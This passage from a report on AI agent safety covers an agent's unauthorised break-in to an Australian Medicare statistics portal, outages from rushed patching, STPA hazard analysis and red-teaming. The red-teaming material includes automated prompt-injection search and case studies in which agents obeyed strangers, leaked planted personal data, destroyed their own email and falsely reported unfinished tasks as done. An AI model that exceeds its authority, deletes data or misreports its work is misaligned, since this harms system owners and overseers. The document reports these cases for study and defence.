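In the incidents described so far, the agent damaged a system that belonged to its own users. In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI broke into a system that belonged to the Australian government, which had no part in deploying the agent.

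According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had access to the internet, including the public pages of an online service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but it had no authority to read anything else on that service.

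Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare statistics service, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

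The damage was slight. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way to regain access. The portal holds only non-sensitive statistics, and an outage there would not have stopped Medicare from paying claims. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Part of the complaint was that OpenAI's notification did not reach the responsible agency until 83 days after the breach.

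The argument is about responsibility, since nobody seriously disputes what the agent did. Amazon's reasoning about Cost Explorer could also apply here, because any intruder could have used the server's flaw, with or without AI, but that is a poor defence for the company whose agent was the intruder. OpenAI told the BBC that it had learned of the breach in August while reviewing "misaligned model activity", which places the problem partly in the model's behaviour. The government has concentrated on developers. It plans a regulator that can impose penalties, and one suggestion it received was a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

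OpenAI and Services Australia could each have listed the breach in advance, but under different descriptions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the official inquiry, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* notes that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago". OpenAI could therefore have listed "the agent breaks into someone else's system to finish a research task", and perhaps had. Services Australia, which runs the portal, would surely have listed intruders, and a defence against intruders need not depend on whether they are human.

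PM&C found that the government's response procedures were well designed and tested for malicious attacks but not for novel incidents like this one, in which the intruder was a research tool with no malicious person behind it. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so they did not consider its wider implications early. An operator that runs no agents can still be affected by the unanticipated behaviour of others' agents, and a hazard list based on the operator's own equipment will not include that behaviour.

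According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models were behind a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

### The outages of November 2026

In the first half of November 2026, an unusual number of American services failed. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists a nationwide halt to flights, days without core Microsoft services, disruptions at several banks and the loss of a network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information. These services are far more central to critical infrastructure than Cost Explorer or a statistics portal. Many people suspected an AI-driven attack, but officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, and the Secretary of Homeland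 Security, Markwayne Mullin, put the certainty at 98%.

The causes were mixed. The government said flights were grounded because a replacement of old copper wiring with fibre had gone wrong and overwhelmed ageing equipment, according to *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). That has nothing to do with AI. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner blamed the bank and NSA outages on botched patches, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). AI models had been finding security flaws faster, and technical staff were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use similar models to exploit them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same explanation and includes the remark that "complex systems fail in boring ways". On 24 November, officials were still blaming the push to fix vulnerabilities, and ABC News asked outside experts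 about that explanation in *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

If the officials are right, no agent exceeded its task or permissions. The models were meant to find flaws and found a great many, and the harm came from the work people had to do to fix them. Forlini notes that Bank of America had 3,000 employees repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, and brought in another 1,000 people on contract. A congressional official quoted by Tangermann said that organisations were applying more patches at once than their systems could handle.

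A team that installs more patches can expect more serious failures, even if the quality of the patches stays the same. If one patch in 500 breaks something important, a team that installs 20 patches a month can expect a serious failure about once every two years. At 1,000 patches a month, it can expect two a month, and probably more, because it will have less time to test each patch.

Experts Forlini interviewed disagree about how worrying this is. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, calls it a failure of implementation. He says the AI may lack information about what else a fix will break, and the person approving the patch sees only a recommendation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying faults, and compares the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack. Steinhauer's view seems plausible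 for old code, which is finite, but less so if organisations keep adding new code at the present rate.

AI may have contributed to the outages in more ways than by finding the flaws. Forlini points out that it is unclear what information the tools gave the people who installed the patches, and whether it overstated the danger or included recommendations to make changes in bulk. On present evidence, though, Tangermann's headline overstates AI's role, because AI was one of several reasons for the rush and people decided how to respond.

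A list of an agent's possible actions, however long, would not have included these outages. To foresee them, an analyst would have had to ask what happens to an organisation when the number of known flaws suddenly multiplies. Experienced operations teams already knew that hurried changes cause outages, but applying that knowledge here required an analysis of staffing and testing, which a team evaluating an AI model would not normally carry out.

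### Counting the cases

The incidents show that agents do these things outside the laboratory, and that the same few kinds of behaviour recur: deleting the wrong target, choosing a destructive repair, using a key that nobody meant the agent to have, and entering a system without authority. Estimating how often they happen is much harder. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI, so it has an interest in finding such cases, but the larger problem is that nobody knows how many runs they came from. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if they came from a million comparable runs and one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion, a difference that could decide whether an operator installs an agent.

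OpenAI has come closest to giving the total number of runs needed to calculate how often such breaches happen. Information Age reports that the company found the Medicare breach in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Dividing the number of breaches by that total would give a very small rate, but it would not apply to any real deployment, because in most of the runs the agent probably had no opportunity to break into anything, and some would have involved models or settings that no customer will ever use.

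The count of incidents is also unreliable. The Cost Explorer interruption became public only because employees talked to a newspaper two months later. Other cases never become incidents because somebody catches them, and these near misses rarely appear in any public count. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's database if anyone had released it.

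Most publicly reported incidents are sudden and obvious, such as the deletion of a database. An agent that quietly chose a weaker setting, or persuaded a tired engineer of the wrong diagnosis, may have done more harm without anyone tracing it to the agent. The public record therefore probably overrepresents deletions.

Classification also distorts the record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the Cost Explorer case carefully and gives Amazon's denial alongside the allegation, but its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause. Anyone who totals the database by cause will therefore treat the cause of this incident as settled, although the people involved still dispute it.

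Engineers and scripts also delete production databases, so an operator deciding whether to use agents needs to compare how often agents fail with how often the alternative fails at the same work, with the same permissions, over the same number of tasks. Published incidents don't allow this comparison, but an operator could make it from its own logs if they record uneventful runs as well as failures.

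## Hazard analysis: deriving unsafe actions from the structure of the system

Hazard analysis works from a system's design, so it can identify unsafe actions before anything goes wrong, whereas incident records cover only what has already gone wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that best suits AI agents, produces a finite list of unsafe actions even when nobody could list all of an agent's possible behaviours. The quality of the system diagram used in the analysis limits the quality of that list.

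### Methods that look for broken parts

Safety engineers have analysed hazards since about 1950, and three of their older methods are still widely used. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part can fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they use guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to ask what happens if each intended function deviates. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that safety engineers traditionally assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended. Many of them began to examine the intended function itself only with autonomous vehicles.

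The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which nothing broke. In Washington state, a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as designed, whereas an FMEA of it would have listed failures such as dead batteries and faulty sensors.

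Part-by-part analysis is reliable only if a part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system. A language model doesn't, because its output depends on everything in its context. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) adds that fault trees assume an identifiable triggering event, which may not exist when people lose control of a system gradually. It also says that HAZOP assumes each step has a clear design intent. An agent given a goal in words has no list of intended steps. An analyst can still ask a good HAZOP question, such as "what if it deletes more than it should?", but must first decide which of the agent's possible actions to ask about.

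### Losses, hazards and a diagram

STPA comes from Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that nothing kept the system within safe limits, whether or not a part broke.

A hypothetical agent repairs cloud environments, each made up of the servers, databases and network settings that a service runs on. When an alarm fires, the agent reads the logs and can restart an environment, roll it back to an earlier version or delete it. An on-call engineer sets the agent's goal, approves some of its actions and can halt it. This kind of setting is common in teaching the method. For example, a workshop at SREcon EMEA (2025) used a production service with an engineer in charge and a rollback as the action to analyse.

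**Losses.** Analysts begin with the outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable:

- L-1: Customers cannot use the service.
- L-2: Customers permanently lose data.
- L-3: Outsiders obtain customers' data.

**Hazards.** A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough:

- H-1: The service has too little working capacity for its customers (L-1).
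- H-2: Fewer than two recoverable copies of customers' data exist (L-2).
- H-3: Outsiders can reach customers' data (L-3).

None of these hazards mentions the agent. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components or causes at this stage, because analysts who do so tend to overlook other causes later. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Identifying a hazard is useful because it usually comes before the loss. For example, a service with one remaining copy of its data has lost nothing yet, and somebody can still make another copy.

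**System constraints.** Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint. H-2 becomes "at least two recoverable copies of customers' data must exist". Analysts then add what must happen if the constraint is violated. For H-2, the system must detect the missing copy and protect the remaining one.

**Control structure.** The analysts now draw a diagram of who controls what, with the engineer at the top, then the agent, then the cloud platform and the environments it runs. Downward arrows show control actions. The engineer sets goals, approves and halts, and the agent restarts, rolls back and deletes. Upward arrows show feedback, such as logs, traffic figures and the agent's reports. Each controller also has a process model, which is the information about the system it uses to make decisions. The agent's process model has to include whether an environment is live and whether a backup exists.

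Drawing this diagram can be enough to expose faults. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus says that a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, but that one with only four immediately showed that a controller was not receiving the information it needed for its decisions. Holthaus writes that software teams design the control path thoughtfully but spend little or no time on the feedback path.

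### Four ways to get a deletion wrong

The next step takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. STPA recognises four types of unsafe control action. For "delete", they give entries like these:

| Type | Example for the cloud-repair agent | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The agent leaves an abandoned environment running after an intruder has taken it over | H-3 |
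| Given when harmful | The agent deletes an environment that is serving customers, or one that holds one of the last two copies of their data | H-1, H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the old environment before the new one has passed its health checks, or deletes a publicly exposed one a day after finding it | H-1, H-3 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A deletion stops after removing the firewall but before removing the database, or a bulk clean-up continues after customers have moved back to one of the environments | H-3, H-1 |

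Reports of the AWS outage of December 2025 describe a deletion of the kind in the second row.

Every entry includes the context that makes the action unsafe, such as "that is serving customers". An entry without one would be useless, because designers would never have included an action that was always unsafe. The context describes the true state of the system, not any mistake behind the action. The correct entry is "the agent deletes a live environment" rather than "the agent deletes an environment that it has mistaken for a test copy", because the mistake is a cause and belongs to a later step.

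Strictly, the fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time. It would not apply to an instantaneous delete command, but it can apply to cloud deletions, which often take minutes and remove resources one by one. If the platform had separate commands to start and cancel a deletion, the same problems would appear as a cancellation given too early or too late. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to check an action's settings for values that are too large, too small or in the wrong direction. This check would identify the case of an agent that deletes ten environments when asked to delete one.

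Turned round, each unsafe action becomes a constraint on the controller, such as "the agent must not delete an environment that is serving customers".

### Why the list is finite

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete" because a controller either gives an action or doesn't. If it does, the action may be wrong for the situation, right but badly timed, or right at first but stopped too soon or continued too long. Three control actions therefore make a table of 12 cells to examine. An agent with 30 tools can make about 10^22 different sequences of 15 tool calls, but if each tool is one control action, the table has only 120 cells.

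The number falls so far because the table ignores how the agent arrived at an action. Millions of different sequences can end in the deletion of a live environment, and they all belong in one cell. The cell also covers causes that no analyst would think of, such as irrelevant memories in the agent's context.

Only the types are complete, however, and each cell can hold any number of contexts. Analysts can make the contexts countable by describing them with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the environment is serving customers, whether it holds one of the last two copies of their data, whether its replacement has passed its checks, and whether an intruder controls the environment. These four questions give 16 contexts, which combine with the four types to give 64 cases for "delete". Each further question doubles the number, and the method does not prove that the analysts asked the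 right questions. They could easily forget to ask whether the engineer is rolling back the same environment at that moment.

The count also depends on the agent having a short list of distinct actions. Many agents can use a command line, which in effect gives them a single control action, "run a command". The table would then have only four cells, and an entry such as "runs a command when harmful" would be too general to be useful. Analysts have to split the action into kinds, such as deleting files, changing access rights and sending data out. This list is open-ended, so they will miss commands that fit none of the kinds they chose.

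### From an unsafe action to its causes

The remaining step is to work out why each unsafe action might occur. Google, whose reliability engineers have adopted STPA, sorts the causes into four groups. For a deletion that takes down a live environment, they might include the following:

- The agent has correct information and decides badly, for example by taking "the old environment" to mean the wrong one.
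- The feedback is wrong or missing, for example because the inventory labels a live environment as a test copy.
- The platform never receives an instruction, such as the agent's request to cancel a deletion already under way.
- The platform behaves wrongly, for example by removing a database that the deleted environment shared with a live one.

Google's own example is an outage in 2021. A program called the quota rightsizer monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used, and reduced the allowance of any service that consistently used less than its allowance. It received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service and, as designed, calculated a much smaller allowance. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but notified nobody. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage. Engineers had put great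 effort into the program's calculations but much less into the figures it received.

Google doesn't say whether its engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage, so this example shows that STPA can explain such an event, but not that it would have predicted it. The company's broader claim is more relevant to enumeration. It says that each of its analyses took weeks of engineering time and that together they found hundreds of scenarios before they led to outages, though nobody can know how many of those scenarios would have occurred.

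The rightsizer was conventional software, so engineers could read its algorithm and confirm that it was correct. If an agent did the same job, they could list bad decisions as a possible cause but could not rule them out by reading anything. Enforcing the constraint outside the agent is therefore safer.

### Turning hazards into rules that software can enforce

Doshi and colleagues worked out how to do this in January 2026, using the calendar agent that revealed a user's medical appointment to coworkers. They identified the people affected and what each of them values, then turned those values into losses. The user values privacy and the other people at a meeting value timely notice, so leaks and delays both count as losses. They derived two requirements from these losses. Emails about an event must contain only essential details, with nothing private unless the user authorises it, and the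 agent must promptly tell all attendees about any change.

A program can't check whether a detail is "essential" or a notice "prompt", so the researchers translated the requirements into stricter rules:

- **Data flow:** Event details are private to anyone not attending. Information derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- **Tool order:** After each change to an event, the agent's next step must be to send one email to every attendee.

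In their design, a separate program intercepts and checks every tool call before it runs, so the agent cannot bypass the rules. Each rule belongs to one of four enforcement tiers. The last column of the table shows how the tiers apply to the cloud-repair agent.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Cloud-repair agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist (always refuse) | Putting private data into an email | Deleting an environment that is serving customers |
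| Mustlist (always require) | Emailing every attendee after a change | Checking the service's health after a rollback |
| Allowlist (permit without asking) | The first notice to each attendee after a change | Restarting a server that stores no data |
| Confirmation (ask the user) | Including private information in an email | Deleting any environment that stores data |

The rules depend on labels. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, so that each tool must have labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A label can also be "unsure", which triggers a request for confirmation. Wrong labels are more dangerous than unsure ones. If the inventory labels a live environment as a test copy, the blocklist will not stop the agent from deleting it, so the feedback problem that affected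 Google's rightsizer can also make the rules fail.

The researchers then checked the design with Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. They described the tools, messages, labels and steps of execution, and wrote each hazard as a true-or-false condition, such as "private data has reached an unauthorised tool". Alloy's analyser searches every possible trace (a sequence of steps) up to a fixed size for one in which the condition is true. It quickly found leaks when the rules were absent, but none once the rules and confirmation steps were in place. Harmless traces were still possible, such as moving a meeting and notifying everyone without revealing anything private.

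The fact that some harmless traces remained is important because rules can obstruct one another. One cautious option in the paper blocks emails after the agent has listed the user's events. If that block lasted for the whole session, an agent that had to list events to find a clash could never send the notices that the mustlist requires. A check only for leaks would miss this problem, because even an agent that can do nothing would pass it.

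An exhaustive check gives far more assurance than a set of tests, which only sample the possible traces. But this check covers only a formal model of a small agent with three tools and one task, up to a chosen size, so it would miss a leak that needs a longer trace. In the model, an email is a labelled piece of data, so the guarantee also assumes that the label "private" stays attached when a language model rewords the appointment. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

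They deliberately chose a task-specific agent, arguing that general-purpose agents have such a wide scope that it is hard to state precise safety requirements for them. They add that some safety-critical settings may warrant very limited autonomy or no agent at all. This still leaves operators some room, because only the task and the set of actions have to be narrow. A repair agent that can only restart, roll back and delete is closer to the calendar agent than to a general assistant, even if a general-purpose model makes its decisions.

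### The engineer's control over the agent

The diagram for the cloud service also shows the engineer controlling the agent, and this control can fail too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) models a similar arrangement with a human controller, a process that contains an AI, a channel for commands and a channel for feedback. (STAMP is the theory of accidents on which STPA rests.) For each part, the paper examines how the characteristics of AI could lead to a loss of control. It then provides a table of prompts for analysts to use when they look for causes.

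Several of the entries can occur without dramatic misbehaviour by the AI. People may know they should take an AI offline but not do it because critical services depend on it. In STPA's terms, "halt" is not given when needed. An organisation may relax its checks after a lucky period without accidents. An agent may work so fast that its supervisor has to predict its actions instead of reacting to them, and predictions about a complex AI are likely to be poor.

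Other entries concern AI that deceives its supervisors or resists shutdown. In one of the more surprising entries, the AI understands the system better than the person in charge and refuses an order because obeying it would breach a safety constraint. It would be wrong to list every refusal as a failure, because if an engineer told the cloud-repair agent to delete an environment that held the last copy of customers' data, refusing would be the safe response.

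Barrett and colleagues tried the table on a hypothetical agent that reads chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags bomb threats. In one scenario they identified, adding a single keyword to the agent's instructions could change how it flags everything else and make it less accurate overall. They describe the table as straightforward to apply, but they wrote it themselves and did not compare it with any other method. They also warn that no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to find every hazard.

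The study does not cover systems in which an AI is the controller, or groups of agents. The cloud-repair agent is a controller because it decides what happens to the environments. The table can therefore help analysts examine how the engineer supervises the agent, but it was not built for examining the agent's decisions about what to delete.

### Using AI to do the analysis

Filling in hundreds of cells is tedious, so researchers tried giving the work to language models. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two experienced analysts judged a model's suggestions for a simple water heater. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with human experts on a car's emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. With careful design ChatGPT could do better than the experts, but it was too unreliable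 to use without human intervention, and its results tended to be less comprehensive. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far stronger. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported high accuracy when models completed parts of real analyses.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that divides the analysis between a language model and ordinary code. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and unsafe type, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why the type doesn't apply. This is an improvement on asking the model for a list of hazards, because it can't skip a combination.

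The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors. They turned these hazards into eight rules for governing the tool, alongside 21 rules for how it should write an analysis. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models produced text matching 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight governance rules, while a weaker pair matched 12 writing rules and three governance rules.

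These scores are less impressive than they look because the models' instructions already contained all 29 rules and the scoring program only searched for keywords. Runs without any rules in the instructions provide better evidence. Over three such runs, the weaker pair matched an average of 4.7 of the eight governance rules, compared with 3.0 when it had the full set, so the models were not simply repeating what they had read. The researchers report that an early jump to full coverage with the strongest instructions disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter conditions.

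The 21 writing rules did improve the tool's conduct, raising its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The researchers measured this with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, for instance by encouraging the model to invent a safety standard.

The models differed widely in how many unsafe control actions they produced, which is the most useful result for enumeration. Five models analysed an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, and each model's average ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the tool analysed itself, four models produced 48, 48, 128 and 248. The code makes exactly four slots for each control action, so those models must have identified 12, 12, 32 and 62 control actions in the same description. Since the code made every table complete, the whole difference came from the diagrams. No human safety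 engineers have scored the analyses, so it is not yet known whether the longest list is thorough or merely padded.

### What the method misses

A control action that is missing from the diagram will also be missing from the table, and no later step is certain to restore it. Leveson and Thomas argue that many errors in a diagram do little harm. For example, analysts who mistake a control action for feedback will still find the problem when they look for causes. But they can do so only if the diagram includes the arrow, whatever its label.

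Analysts usually diagram the control paths that designers intended, but an agent can use any path it finds. A diagram of PocketOS's systems, for instance, would probably have shown no arrow from the coding agent to the production database, which the agent reached with a stray key, by Smith's account. Analysts would need a full inventory of stray keys to draw such arrows, but a company is unlikely to have one because it would presumably remove any stray keys it found.

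STPA also gives no probabilities, because Leveson and Thomas doubt that anyone can assign meaningful failure rates to software or people. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected one venting incident in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves an operator with hundreds of scenarios to rank by severity alone. Two unsafe deletions that would destroy the same data rank equally, even if one is likely every month and the other once in a century.

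The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts working from the same sources to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods based on judgement, and say the purpose of the procedure is to let others audit those judgements. They did not measure how much analysts vary. Tetteh and colleagues' counts come closest to doing so, but they compare language models, and human experts might differ less or in other ways.

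Google's experience suggests that skill matters a great deal. Holthaus reports that participants in a two-day workshop struggled to choose the right level of detail for their diagrams, and that most people who attended a later course on the whole method never tried it on their own systems. The method's teachers are trying to make it depend less on talent. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a fixed form for causal scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. At a March 2026 workshop, described in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), participants practised by drawing the control structure of a team that responds to software outages.

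Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. This is the right kind of test because it measures foresight, but the summary comes from the people who developed and teach the method. One could run a similar test for AI agents by giving several teams the design of a system that later failed, without telling them about the failure, and counting how many teams listed it. None of the AI studies described here did this.

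## Red-teaming: searching for failures by trying to cause them

Red-teamers try to make a running system fail, record what happens and pass the results to people who can repair it. Because they work on the system itself, they can discover paths that a hazard analyst's diagram leaves out, for instance by watching an agent use a stray key.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. Few AI researchers knew the term before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, a hacker conference hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

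### How a red team works

Suppose a team wants to test the hypothetical cloud-repair agent, which can restart, roll back or delete the environments that a service runs on. The team first chooses the target, which could be the model alone, the agent with its tools, or the whole service including the engineer who approves deletions. It also chooses which harms to look for, and the losses listed in a hazard analysis, such as permanent loss of customers' data, are a good place to start.

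Next the team builds a copy of the environment, with the same tools and permissions, similar logs and invented customer data. Small details matter because anything in the agent's context can affect what it does. If the team leaves old passwords out of the copy, for example, its tests won't show what the agent does when it finds one.

The team then generates attempts to cause failures. Much of the published work concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email, web page or file and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such failures. Its program reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and maps how planted text could travel from the place where an outsider could put it, through the tool that reads it and the model's planning, to a harmful action. When the researchers removed this map, the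 program found no failures. One component proposes tests on unexplored routes, and another follows up promising ones. Each proposal names only a harm, a method and a place, and a separate component writes out the full test. This keeps the program from using its whole budget on rewording one idea.

An agent may report that it has finished a task when it hasn't, so testers need to check the state of the system itself. ASPIRE counts a failure only if fixed rules confirm that the harm occurred and the record of the run links it to the planted text. A language model helps to interpret confusing runs, but its output alone can't confirm a failure. Testers can also misread results. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, at first recorded 91 refusals by a Claude model, but a later check of the logs showed that all 91 were error messages from an overloaded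 server.

The team also has to group its results, since rewordings of the same attack shouldn't count as separate discoveries. He and colleagues treat each distinct combination of harm, method and place as one vulnerability. An operator might prefer to group results by broader failure modes, such as "the agent deletes a resource that is still in use". Either choice is reasonable, but it largely determines how many failures a team counts, so totals from different studies are rarely comparable.

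Finally, teams have to repair the faults they find. Majumdar and colleagues want them to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. They warn that red-teaming otherwise becomes a performance. Verifying the fix is especially important for models. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study in which developers trained a model to resist attacks that mostly followed two templates. Afterwards, the success rate of attacks of an unfamiliar kind rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A team therefore has to repeat its old tests after each repair and also search for new failures.

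### What comes from cybersecurity

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming should be a branch of the older practice of cybersecurity red-teaming. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none mentioned agreeing terms beforehand or scanning the wider system for weaknesses. The cybersecurity papers covered those stages better but described no attacks on AI components.

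AI red teams can borrow several practices from cybersecurity. Rules of engagement specify in advance which systems testers may touch. A threat model describes who might cause harm and what access they have. Under coordinated disclosure, people who find a flaw tell its owner privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. Cybersecurity teams also have mature libraries of testing tools.

AI makes red-teaming more difficult. A typical software flaw comes from one mistake, such as a missing check on user input, and a programmer can often correct it with a small code change. A model's failure may appear only in rare situations, its cause may be obscure, and there may be no way to patch it. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating such a weakness as a permanent class of problem and building defences around the model. One such defence is the program that Doshi and colleagues designed to check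 every tool call. Testers also have to allow for chance, because an attempt that fails once may succeed on the next try.

Some specialists oppose the merger with cybersecurity. They think that AI needs its own disclosure centres and its own rules for rewarding people who report flaws, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether it runs through AI or ordinary software. This reply is strong for infrastructure, where ordinary software surrounds an AI agent. Separate teams could each approve their half of the system and miss a failure that occurs only when the two halves interact.

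### Testing the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues distinguish red-teaming a model from red-teaming a system, and think current practice concentrates far too much on models. Their system red-teaming covers seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and begins by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. It involves lawyers, managers and domain experts as well as engineers.

Testing a model alone misses failures that depend on something outside it, such as a tool, a permission, another agent or a person who trusts the agent's reports. If a tester asks a chatbot to delete a confidential email, the worst result is a bad answer. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when someone made that request to an agent with a working email account.

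The agent had no tool for deleting emails because its setup was incomplete. The person asking, who was not the agent's owner, kept pressing. The agent eventually suggested resetting its whole email setup, asked for confirmation and went ahead. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, and the agent had cut off its own access to email. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

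This failure depended on four things that a test of the model's answers would not have included: a missing tool, the power to reset the account, a stranger's persistence, and a second copy of the message on another company's server.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues set up six agents, each on its own isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and the power to run any command on their machines, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to break them, in whatever ways they could think of. The resulting paper contains eleven main case studies, one of which the team ran after the two weeks had ended. They cover these kinds of failure:

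| Kind of failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Obeying people without authority | An agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails |
| Disclosing sensitive information | An agent passed on a Social Security number and bank details that the researchers had planted |
| Destructive action | An agent disabled its own email to protect a secret |
| Runaway use of resources | Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days |
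| Denial of service | An owner's mail server stopped working under the load of incoming messages |
| Accepting a false identity | An agent took an impostor for its owner and deleted its memory files |
| Spreading unsafe practice | An agent gave another agent a set of rules that an outsider controlled |
| False reporting | Agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished |

The researchers chose open-ended probing because it suits "unknown unknowns", failures that nobody has thought to look for. Most of the kinds of failure they found were already known, and they note that five of the ten categories in a 2025 industry list of risks for language-model applications match their cases. The study mainly showed new circumstances in which known kinds of failure can occur. This is still useful to an operator who has "excessive agency" on a checklist but has never considered that an agent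 might destroy its own email to keep a promise to a stranger.

One failure does look new. An agent read its own earlier messages in a shared chat channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes. It's hard to see how anyone would have listed this failure beforehand, and a test with one agent and no shared channel could not have produced it.

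The agents also withstood some attempts. They refused to forge an email or alter stored records. Two of them rejected a false claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. A pass-or-fail test would have counted this as a success, even though the agents checked the claim by asking the account that the impostor supposedly controlled.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are. They didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their cases. They also gave the agents far more freedom than a bank or grid operator should, and ran them on immature software with frequent faults of its own.

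### People, programs and mixed teams

Human testers notice things they were not looking for, but they are slow and expensive, and their work is hard to repeat. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated search with manual testing by experts on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. With the same number of queries, the automated search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities and the experts found 12.

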